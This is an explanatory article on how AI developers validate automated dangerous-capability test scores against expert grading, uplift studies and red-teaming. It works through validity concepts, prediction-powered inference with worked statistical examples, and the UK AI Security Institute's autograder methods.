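# Validating cheap AI evaluation scores against intensive expert assessment

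## What cheap scores and expert assessments each measure

AI developers and government institutes test new language models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They cannot measure these outcomes directly without letting them happen, so they rely on substitutes. The cheap substitute is an automated test, in which a program marks the model's answers to a fixed set of questions or exercises. Within days, this produces a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for a capability that is costly to measure directly. The other substitute, *expert assessment*, includes grading by specialists, red-teaming (specialists deliberately trying to get harmful help out of a model), laboratory studies and simulated attacks. It comes closer to measuring the outcome but costs too much to repeat for every model. Validation means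 comparing proxy scores with expert assessments often enough to know how far to trust the scores.

### Three questions behind one score

Suppose a new model scores 70% on an automated biology test, and someone at the company has to decide whether it could help a novice in a laboratory. Strictly, the 70% is only the share of items that a program marked correct. Getting from there to a decision takes answers to three separate questions:

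1. Does the autograder mark the same work as an expert would?
2. Does the score predict success in realistic conditions?
3. What does that success imply for harm?

An *autograder* is a program, usually a language model with a marking guide, that grades another model's output. Multiple-choice items can be marked against an answer key, which leaves little room for dispute. On free text, such as a plan for rescuing a failed experiment, an autograder can give a high mark to a fluent answer that a virologist would reject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (public test sets with a scoring rule) to see which benchmarks rank the models similarly. Among the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared use of language-model judges strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), while a shared subject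 did not (−0.06). Some of this effect may come from the long answers that such judges read rather than from the judging, so the result is a reason for caution about autograders but doesn't prove that they are unreliable.

Even a perfectly marked test differs from work in a laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and pointed out that question-and-answer tests leave out physical skill and access to equipment. It also noted that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The 70% model's score therefore doesn't settle how much risk it adds. A more direct test is an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares people's success at a task with and without access to an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*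 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public uplift study in a laboratory, found no significant rise in completed work, although the models used did well on biology benchmarks.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a general check in which testers measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, each consisting of a safe proxy and the real target, and require a minimum correlation between the two sets of results. The paper recommends a minimum of 0.25, which is lenient because at that correlation, uplift on the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variance in uplift on the target.

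The harm a successful experiment could do depends on who carries it out. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor gains information but still lacks expertise and hands-on skill, an organised group can pool skills to turn the same information into working capacity, and an insider can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States gain relatively less because they already have so much capability. The baseline also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools, such as a search engine, already allow. A model could score 70% and still provide no uplift if a novice with a search engine does just as well.

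Developers write their rules in terms of potential harm rather than test scores. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, for example, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A test score alone can't show whether a model meets that description, so some developers also set an *indicative threshold*, a proxy score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may be near the real threshold. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described how his team at Anthropic tried to build thresholds by combining levels of narrow skills, such as hacking, planning and social engineering, and concluded that it could not defend the combinations. The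 team then measured single interactions in more realistic settings, simulated hundreds of thousands of them over a year's deployment, and worked backwards to a threshold. He said this still did not tell them exactly where to set it.

Decent answers to all three questions do not guarantee a decent answer overall. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates evidence that scores track an ability from evidence that the ability predicts an outside result. For example, if an autograder's marks correlate at 0.7 with experts' marks, and experts' marks correlate at 0.7 with success in the laboratory, the correlation between the autograder's marks and laboratory success could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.00 (0.49 ± 0.51). The autograder's marks might not predict laboratory success at all, so someone has to measure that relation directly.

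### Elicitation and saturation

The 70% also depends on how hard the testers tried. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do, and it can affect scores more than the differences between models do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cyber security. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound.

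A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that two of the three most common public biology benchmarks were already largely saturated. Desai and colleagues discard a benchmark if the normalised gap between the best and median models is below 0.05, which excluded four of their 56. Saturation makes it hard both to rank models and to validate the benchmark, because scores that hardly vary are unlikely to correlate strongly with expert assessments.

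### Validity, reliability and comparability

Psychologists met most of these problems decades ago, with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

| Property | Meaning | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the capability it claims to measure | A test of laboratory troubleshooting lacks it if models can pass by recalling textbook facts |
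| Criterion validity | The degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an independent outcome that matters | Models with higher virology scores give novices more help at the bench |
| Reliability | The degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result | One model takes the same test on two days and scores 70% and 71% |
| Comparability | The property that equal scores mean equal capability across models, dates and test versions | A 70% on this year's version reflects the same skill as a 70% on last year's |

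The distinction between criterion validity and construct validity goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Criterion validity, the kind already familiar at the time, is assessed by correlating test scores with an independent measure of the outcome. It is enough for an employer who uses a block-stacking test only to predict good work. Construct validity matters when no available outcome fully defines the quality in question. In the paper's example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but it is only initial evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The investigator would also want the scores to agree with friends' ratings of tenseness, and to be unrelated to social class or career plans, to rule out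 the rival theory that the test measures academic ambition.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. He named two ways an interpretation can fail. The test can be too narrow and miss part of the capability, as a written biology test misses manual skill, or the score can depend on something irrelevant. For example, a model scores too low if it can solve the problem but garbles the required output format, and too high if the questions were in its training data.

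Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turned this into a procedure for AI. The evaluator first states the claim and determines whether it concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which is abstract. The wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim asserts, the more evidence the claim needs. A high score on mathematical olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a score of 70% on a biology test might be enough on its own to support the claim that a model answers written virology questions well, but the claim that the model could help a novice in a laboratory needs much more evidence.

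Sometimes there is no gold-standard measure to compare a test with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework to tests for AI systems slipping out of human control, and leaves out criterion validity for this reason.

Reliability is easier to establish, so people read too much into it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. Testers also can't assume that scores are reliable. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, and found an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four where a program looks for an exact string in a free-text answer. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Only three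 models appeared in both datasets, so both figures are rough.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that giving every model the identical test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. A fixed prompt may work well for one model and badly for another, in which case the comparison is fairer if the prompt differs between them.

### How often AI benchmarks meet these standards

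Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search and an automated screen cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the authors chose some of the items by convenience sampling, taking whatever data was at hand. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell from the paper whether a three-point lead is noise.

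Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the papers. That figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggest that their design captures users' intentions better. A smaller share, 31.2%, compare their results with a more realistic setting, which is more relevant to whether scores predict real outcomes.

When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers for the review, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more important limit here is that the review covers peer-reviewed conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal review. The omitted benchmarks include several of the tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities, and there seems little reason to assume that these tests do better.

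Bean and colleagues counted what authors wrote about validity, while Desai and colleagues tested it. They found that benchmarks sharing a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often produce model rankings that are only weakly related. Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" rank models so similarly that they may measure the same thing. One widely reported bias test agrees more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or bad reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may only mean that a concept such as bias has many aspects. They also left out tests that need human graders or several turns of interaction, so their results apply less directly to tests of long tasks.

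### Why expert assessment is a better reference but not the truth

A specialist who grades an answer can catch errors that the marking guide doesn't cover, and a laboratory trial includes practical mistakes, such as spilled reagents and misread labels, that a quiz leaves out. This makes expert assessment the better reference, although it also has measurement errors.

Experts disagree with one another, and their judgements can rest on very little. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may well be as good a guide to rigidity as that rating. Red-teaming has had a similar weakness. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* observes that expert assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative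 judgement, without control groups, randomisation or preset statistical thresholds.

People can come to trust a proxy more than the reference used to validate it. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. According to Cronbach and Meehl, this happened because different observers got the same reading, melting points proved stable, and eventually a theory explained why the mercury rose. No automated test of dangerous capabilities has a record like that, so expert assessment keeps priority more or less by default until one does.

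Trials don't rely on impressionistic judgement, but they are small. In the study by Hong and colleagues, nine of the 153 novices completed the core workflow, four with AI models and five without. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will be too small to have real statistical power, and recommends weighing the numbers together with qualitative observation.

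Small trials are also easy to interpret with too much confidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and the developer concludes from this that neither model gives novices material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier makes the result less certain in both directions, and comparing two models cannot show how much either helps relative to having no model, so it would have been safer to call the study inconclusive.

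Even a laboratory trial with a bigger sample could misestimate uplift. Ho and Berg note that a trial can overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can also understate uplift, since a real attacker may have more time and determination than a volunteer.

Finally, each result applies to the models tested at the time. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but the finding applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours' training in using them. The lower-bound argument of Barnett and Thiergart therefore applies to expert assessments as much as to proxy scores. Differences in timing and test conditions also limit which results can be used for *calibration*, which means estimating how proxy scores relate to expert assessments so that one can be converted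 into the other with a stated error. For example, a 70% score that a bare model earned in March can't be paired with an August trial that gave novices a newer version with search tools, because the two don't measure the same thing.

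## Correcting automated grades with a random sample of expert grades

It is fairly easy to check whether an autograder marks answers as an expert would, because both can mark the same answers. The obstacle is cost. A developer with 1,100 answers to a biology test can't pay virologists to read them all, but it can pay them to read 100. If it picks those 100 at random, the autograder's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest. The procedure has four steps:

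1. The autograder marks every answer.
2. The developer draws a random subsample, and experts mark it without seeing the autograder's marks.
3. The developer compares the two sets of marks on the subsample to find out how far off the autograder is on average.
4. It corrects the overall score for that error and reports a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error left in the result.

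The corrected score estimates the pass rate the experts would have reported if they had graded everything, so it includes any mistakes they would have made. The correction also doesn't establish whether the test score predicts anything about what happens in a laboratory.

### From survey sampling to machine learning

Survey statisticians have used this idea since Jerzy Neyman described it in 1938 under the name *double sampling*. For example, to estimate what families spend on food, which is expensive to measure, a surveyor first asks a large sample about something cheap and related, such as income, and then measures food spending in a smaller sample. Neyman used the cheap answers to sort the population into groups. Later statisticians also used a simpler version, the *difference estimator*, which takes the average of the cheap measure over the large sample and adds the average difference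 (expensive minus cheap) in the small one.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalised this for scientists whose machine-learning system predicts results far more cheaply than an experiment could measure them. An autograder is such a system, since it predicts an expert's mark. For an average, their method is the difference estimator, as they acknowledge, but they extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They assume that the items with and without expensive measurements come from the same distribution, and that the system wasn't built from the data used to correct it, but they assume nothing about how the system works or how accurate it is.

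If the autograder predicts the experts' marks badly, the original method's correction can add more noise than it removes, and the developer would do better to average the experts' marks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, which controls how much the autograder's marks count.

### The estimator and its best weight

The estimate is

estimate = expert mean + λ × (autograder mean on the ungraded answers − autograder mean on the subsample)

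where "ungraded" means that no expert has graded them. With λ = 0 this is the experts' average alone, and with λ = 1 it is the original prediction-powered estimate.

The bracket measures whether the experts happened to get an unusual batch. If the autograder passes 62% of the other answers but only 60% of the ones the experts read, the experts probably drew slightly worse answers than average, so their pass rate should be adjusted up a little. Both batches are random, so the bracket averages to zero over many repetitions. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, and λ affects only its precision.

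Let E be the expert's mark on an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), A the autograder's mark, n the number of answers with both marks, and N the number with only an autograder mark. Then

variance = Var(E)/n − 2λ Cov(E, A)/n + λ² Var(A) (1/n + 1/N)

The middle term is the benefit from marks that move together, and the last term is the noise that the autograder's marks bring in. The variance is smallest at

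best λ = Cov(E, A) / ((1 + n/N) Var(A))

where it equals Var(E)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)), with ρ the correlation between the two sets of marks. Since the variance is a parabola in λ, the original method (λ = 1) beats the experts alone only if the best λ is above one half.

In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled items and predictions of varying quality, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found that the tuned version performed like the original method when the predictions were good, like the expert average when they were bad, and better than both in between. Their proof that tuning never does worse than the experts alone is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the samples grow. A team with 20 expert grades has to estimate λ from those same 20 grades, so it shouldn't rely on that guarantee.

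### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 answers have only autograder marks, and the autograder passes 62% of them. Another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same pool, have both kinds of mark:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder passes | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Autograder fails | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The autograder passes 18 answers that the experts reject and fails only three that they accept, so it overstates the pass rate by 15 percentage points. The variance of the experts' marks is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, the variance of the autograder's marks is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the covariance is 0.42 − 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.15. The best λ is then 0.15 / (1.1 × 0.24), or about 0.57, and the estimated pass rate is 0.45 + 0.57 × (0.62 − 0.60), or about 46%.

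| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograder alone | 62% | 1.5 | none, because the estimate is biased |
| Experts alone (λ = 0) | 45% | 5.0 | 100 |
| Untuned correction (λ = 1) | 47% | 4.6 | about 117 |
| Tuned correction (λ ≈ 0.57) | 46% | 4.0 | about 150 |

The autograder alone gives the most misleading estimate, even though it looks the most precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 65%, while the tuned estimate's runs from 38% to 54%. Most of the value of the exercise comes from discovering that the autograder is misleading, which the 100 expert grades would have revealed without any correction formula. The formula adds as much precision as 50 more expert grades would.

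More automated grading would hardly help. Even with a million answers graded only by the autograder, the 100 expert grades would be worth only about 160, because the gain is limited by how well the automated and expert grades agree, and only the 100 answers with both grades provide information about that agreement.

When the autograder gives only a pass or a fail, a more intuitive calculation produces nearly the same figure. The experts accepted 42 of the 60 answers that the autograder passed (70%) and three of the 40 that it failed (7.5%). The autograder passed 620 of the other answers and failed 380, so those rates imply about 434 + 28 good answers, or 46%. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this a chain-rule estimate. They found that it improved substantially on the difference estimator when autograders give discrete, poorly calibrated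 verdicts, as prompted language models often do.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another alternative, which accounts for the autograder's errors in the estimate by using both the share of good answers that it passes (here 42 of 45, or 93%) and the share of bad answers that it passes (18 of 55, or 33%). These two rates also help explain why a correction for one model can fail on another.

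### Choosing which answers the experts read

So far, every answer had the same chance of going to an expert. A developer can often get a better estimate by having experts grade more of the answers where the autograder is least reliable.

The simplest way is to *stratify*, which means sorting the answers into groups in advance, sampling each group separately, and combining the results according to the groups' sizes. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) sorts answers by the autograder's score, much as Neyman did with his cheap measure, and gives each group its own λ. The best allocation gives more expert grades to groups that are large or in which the gap between the experts' marks and the weighted autograder marks varies a lot. Nobody knows that variation before the experts start, so Fisch and colleagues approximate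 it from the autograder's stated confidence. If that confidence is badly calibrated, the allocation is less efficient, but the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples.

They tested this on existing datasets by hiding most of the human ratings and repeatedly drawing samples. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings with ten groups gave about the same precision as 600 without an autograder. This is probably among their more favourable results. For the same dataset, they also report that PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval by 10% and that stratification increased this to 20%, which is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many ratings rather than twice as many.

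In the worked example, stratifying the answers by the autograder's verdict would barely reduce the standard error, from 4.1 points with proportional sampling to 4.0. The best allocation sends about 74 of the 100 expert grades to answers the autograder passed, since the experts disagree with it more often there. Stratification is useful when the autograder grades some kinds of answer well and others poorly, and a developer can usually guess in advance whether it does.

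*Adaptive* sampling uses earlier grades to decide, answer by answer, which ones go to an expert. Fisch and colleagues describe a method by Zrnic and Candès that sends experts the answers on which the autograder's confidence is lowest. This makes the sample deliberately unrepresentative, so each expert grade needs a weight equal to one divided by the answer's chance of selection. An answer with a one in four chance of selection counts four times. The weights remove the bias, but they can get very large. An answer with a 1% chance would count a hundred times.

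Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, apply this to leaderboards where people choose between two models' answers. These leaderboards have so few votes that their rankings are very uncertain. In an October 2026 snapshot of one public leaderboard for mathematics, the true rank of the top model could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Their method combines weighted votes with a language model's predictions of the votes, and cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments without losing precision. The saving is in money rather than in the number of human judgements, because the method favours cheaper comparisons. They also prove that if the language model is an imperfect judge, some random sampling has to continue indefinitely, because a platform that stops sampling a pair of models at random cannot discover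 that the judge is wrong about that pair.

A developer who only needs to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one can save more expert time. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) notes that answers on which the two versions agree contribute nothing to the difference between them, so experts needn't read those. A language model can help pick out suspicious disagreements for expert review, provided that every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection and the choice doesn't depend on the expert's verdict. If the language model is out of date or biased, the developer wastes some expert time, but the error guarantee still holds.

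A developer can also use only some of the automated marks. Xu and Sun (2026) report in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, partly because good and bad predictions cancel out. They construct a case in which the predictions rise with the true outcome over half the range and fall with it over the other half. The overall covariance is zero, so the best λ is zero and the predictions go unused. Using them only in the half where they rise cuts the variance by up to about 16%. An autograder that marks short factual answers accurately but rewards confident nonsense in long laboratory plans could cause the same problem, which the developer could address by dropping its marks on the long plans.

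### Why a weak judge saves at most half the expert grades

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, at least for pass/fail marks and simple random sampling, no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of marks has a lower variance than the tuned correction. However many answers the autograder marks, it can multiply the effective number of expert grades by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

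They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's true score. This caps the multiplier at two, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most half.

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, an automated judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its grades add no information. A judge that catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones has the same 90% agreement. Its grades are useful, but they only make each expert grade as informative as 1.8 expert grades would be without the judge. When failures are this rare, a judge has to make far fewer mistakes than the model does before its grades help much more than this.

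High agreement alone therefore means little. If a model's true score is 95%, a judge that passes a random 95% of the model's answers will agree with the experts about 90% of the time and have no bias, but its grades will be useless because they are uncorrelated with the experts'. Developers who report an autograder's agreement rate should also report the correlation, which determines the autograder's value, or the full two-by-two table.

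Experiments by Dorner and colleagues suggest that the cap is hard to exceed even where the proof doesn't apply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The best possible multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbots' replies, the multiplier came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, bringing it slightly above two for one more model, which was about five points less accurate than its judge. They also report that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference to model evaluation rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%.

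The theorem's cap of two doesn't apply to the worked example, because the autograder agrees with the experts on 79% of the answers, well above the tested model's 45%. The correlation still limits the savings to about 1.6, so avoiding the cap doesn't guarantee savings above two.

Dorner and colleagues point out that this limit assumes judging is about as hard as doing the task, so it may not apply when judging is much easier. A program that checks whether a simulated attack retrieved a hidden file can be almost perfectly accurate even if no program could carry out the attack. An autograder with a detailed marking guide also has an advantage over the MMLU judges, which had to answer the questions themselves. For a long, open-ended plan in virology, though, it isn't obvious that recognising a fatal flaw is easier than avoiding one, so it seems sensible to assume that automated grades will at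 best halve the number of expert grades needed.

The limit is on how far automated grades can reduce the number of expert grades needed, so it doesn't affect a developer who can afford enough expert grades for a precise estimate. It matters most in tests of the newest models, where experts are scarce and the judge is likely to be older or weaker than the model being tested.

### What breaks the method

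#### Subsamples that aren't random

Suppose the developer in the worked example sends the experts only answers that the autograder passed, since those are the worrying ones. The experts reject 30% of them. If the developer treats 30% as the autograder's error across all answers and subtracts it from the score, the corrected score is 62 − 30 = 32%, when the right answer is about 46%. The mistake makes the model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

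Sampling some answers more often than others is harmless if the developer knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the grades accordingly. The developer can't do this if experts choose what to read, skip the longest answers, or run out of time before they reach the hardest questions, because the chances are then unknown. A useful check is to compare the autograder's pass rate on the subsample with its rate on the rest. The two-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance, but a 20-point gap would mean that something had gone wrong with the sampling. The check can't detect selection based on qualities that don't affect the autograder's grades.

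A random subsample can also contain less information than its size suggests. If the 100 answers come from ten questions with ten attempts each, the autograder may make the same error on all ten attempts at a question. The formulas above treat the answers as independent, so they would give a standard error that is too small.

#### An autograder tuned on the same expert grades

Developers often improve a marking guide by comparing the autograder's marks with the experts' and rewriting the instructions until the marks match. If they then use the same expert grades to estimate the autograder's error, the error will look too small. Setting aside some expert grades for the correction avoids this. When there are too few to split, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that uses the same labelled data both to build the predictor and to correct it. In the paper's tests, this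 gave narrower and more stable intervals than the ordinary method.

#### A correction carried over to a new model

It is tempting to measure the autograder's error once and subtract it from every later model's score. This fails even if the autograder itself behaves in exactly the same way each time. In the worked example, the autograder passes 93% of good answers and 33% of bad ones. A stronger model gives fewer bad answers, so there are fewer for the autograder to pass by mistake, and the overstatement shrinks. With those two rates held fixed, subtracting the old 15 points gives:

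| True pass rate | Autograder's pass rate | After subtracting 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 24% |
| 45% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 81% | 66% |

The old correction is right only for a model like the old one. It overstates the scores of weak models and understates those of strong ones, so a developer could miss the jump in capability that the test was meant to detect. Carrying over the two rates instead of the 15 points would fix this, but only if the rates stay the same. They may change, since a new model could write more persuasively or resemble the judge closely enough for the judge to favour its style. Fisch and colleagues also warn that an autograder becomes a worse measure once developers optimise models against it.

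Dorner and colleagues show how badly uncorrected judges can rank models. When Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, supplied the answer key for the top ten models, their order changed a great deal. In the extreme case of a two-option test where every tested model gets right everything the judge does and more, the judge reverses the order completely, because each additional correct answer counts as a mistake. They also calculate that if we know only that the judge agrees with the truth on a share r of each model's answers, only gaps larger than 2 × (1 − r) are safe from reversal. At 79% agreement, that is 42 percentage points. They conclude that the bias must be estimated separately for each model, so every new model needs its own expert grades. Learning a relation between judge and expert scores across many models instead is a different statistical problem with far fewer data points.

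#### Very rare dangerous outputs

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 would give a novice real help with a weapon. A random sample of 100 expert grades has a 90% chance of containing no such answers. In that case, the experts' average and its estimated variance are both zero, so the formula gives a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%.

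Hofer and colleagues discuss a milder form of this problem. When the sample is small and the true rate is close to zero, the usual confidence interval can extend below zero, so they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. This corrects how the uncertainty is reported but doesn't reduce it.

The factor-of-two limit is also hard to avoid when almost all answers are safe. If 99.9% of answers are safe, a judge that labels every answer safe agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time. A judge with 99.5% agreement does worse than this, and using it can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

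Stratification, which samples flagged and unflagged answers separately, helps more with the answers the autograder flags than with those it misses. Suppose the autograder flags 200 of 100,000 answers. Experts read all 200 and confirm that 60 are dangerous, then read a random 500 of the unflagged answers and find no dangerous ones. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 600 dangerous answers among the 99,800 unflagged, so the true total could be anywhere from 60 to about 660. To bring the possible misses down to 60, the experts would have to read about 5,000 unflagged answers without finding a dangerous one. Few developers could do this for every model, and specialists' time is probably better spent on red-teaming, where they can look for dangerous answers directly, although their findings won't show how often such answers occur.

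## Biology and harm answers: automated graders against specialists

Statistical correction works with any autograder, but a better autograder needs fewer expert grades to correct it. Building a good one for open-ended biology answers takes a lot of specialist time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has published its methods for grading short answers and long laboratory plans. Both accounts date from before February 2025, when the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, so its current practice may differ.

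### Building a grader for short answers

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe question sets that models answer in 100 to 400 words. They rely on these more than on multiple-choice questions, partly because a model can often find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. The disadvantage is that someone has to define a good answer. The grading side of their procedure works roughly like this:

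1. The team writes each question together with marking guidance that says what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect.
2. People or AI systems answer the questions, and the team revises any question or guidance that makes the answers hard to grade. This usually takes two or three rounds.
3. Experts, typically with PhDs in the relevant field, grade a sample of answers.
4. A language model grades the same answers using the guidance, and the team compares the two sets of grades.
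5. The team rewrites the autograder's instructions to fix its errors, then tests it on expert-graded answers that it didn't use for tuning.

The autograder is instructed to treat the guidance as exhaustive and not to bring in outside information. This makes its grades more consistent, but a correct answer that nobody anticipated gets a low grade. Refusals have their own category so that the team can distinguish them from an inability to answer.

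Asking the autograder to reason step by step and showing it examples of graded answers improved it most. Taking the most common of several grades helped less, and five repeats were often enough.

The team checks for bias by comparing the shares of answers that experts and the autograder mark correct, separately for answers from humans and from different AI systems. At the time of writing, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no evidence that autograders favoured their own output. They warn that an autograder that does well on a weak model's answers may do badly on a stronger model's. Experts therefore grade 50 answers per question set from any new system that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family.

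Fifty expert grades are enough to detect a gross failure but too few to measure a bias precisely. In the earlier worked example, the autograder overstated the pass rate by 15 percentage points. With 50 expert grades, the 95% confidence interval for that overstatement would run from about 3 to 27 points.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree on most answers because most answers belong in the same category. Suppose an expert and an autograder each flag 10 of 100 answers as dangerous, but only five of those answers are the same. They still agree on 90 answers, because both flag five and neither flags 85. If each had flagged 10 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 82.

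*Chance-corrected agreement* is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve. The usual version for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the earlier worked example, the autograder and the experts agreed less often, on 79% of answers, but they are the better match because chance alone would have produced only 49% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.59.

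Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two graders, and on an ordered scale it can count a split between "correct" and "partially correct" as a smaller disagreement than one between "correct" and "incorrect". A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For finished question sets, they typically see values between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on who or what wrote the answers.

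### Grading long laboratory plans

A short answer can show that a model knows a fact without showing that it could guide someone through an experiment. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe tests in which a model writes a complete plan. They expect an expert to need several hours to write one well. The marking guide has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The autograder works upwards and stops at the first level with an unmet requirement. A score of 5 or more means the plan is "feasible", with no essential component missing.

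Under this rule, a nearly complete plan and a poor one get the same score if both lack the same early component. The autograder therefore also awards partial credit for each requirement a plan meets. It grades every plan 10 times, and the team reports the median. This reduces the effect of occasional errors, but not of errors the autograder makes every time.

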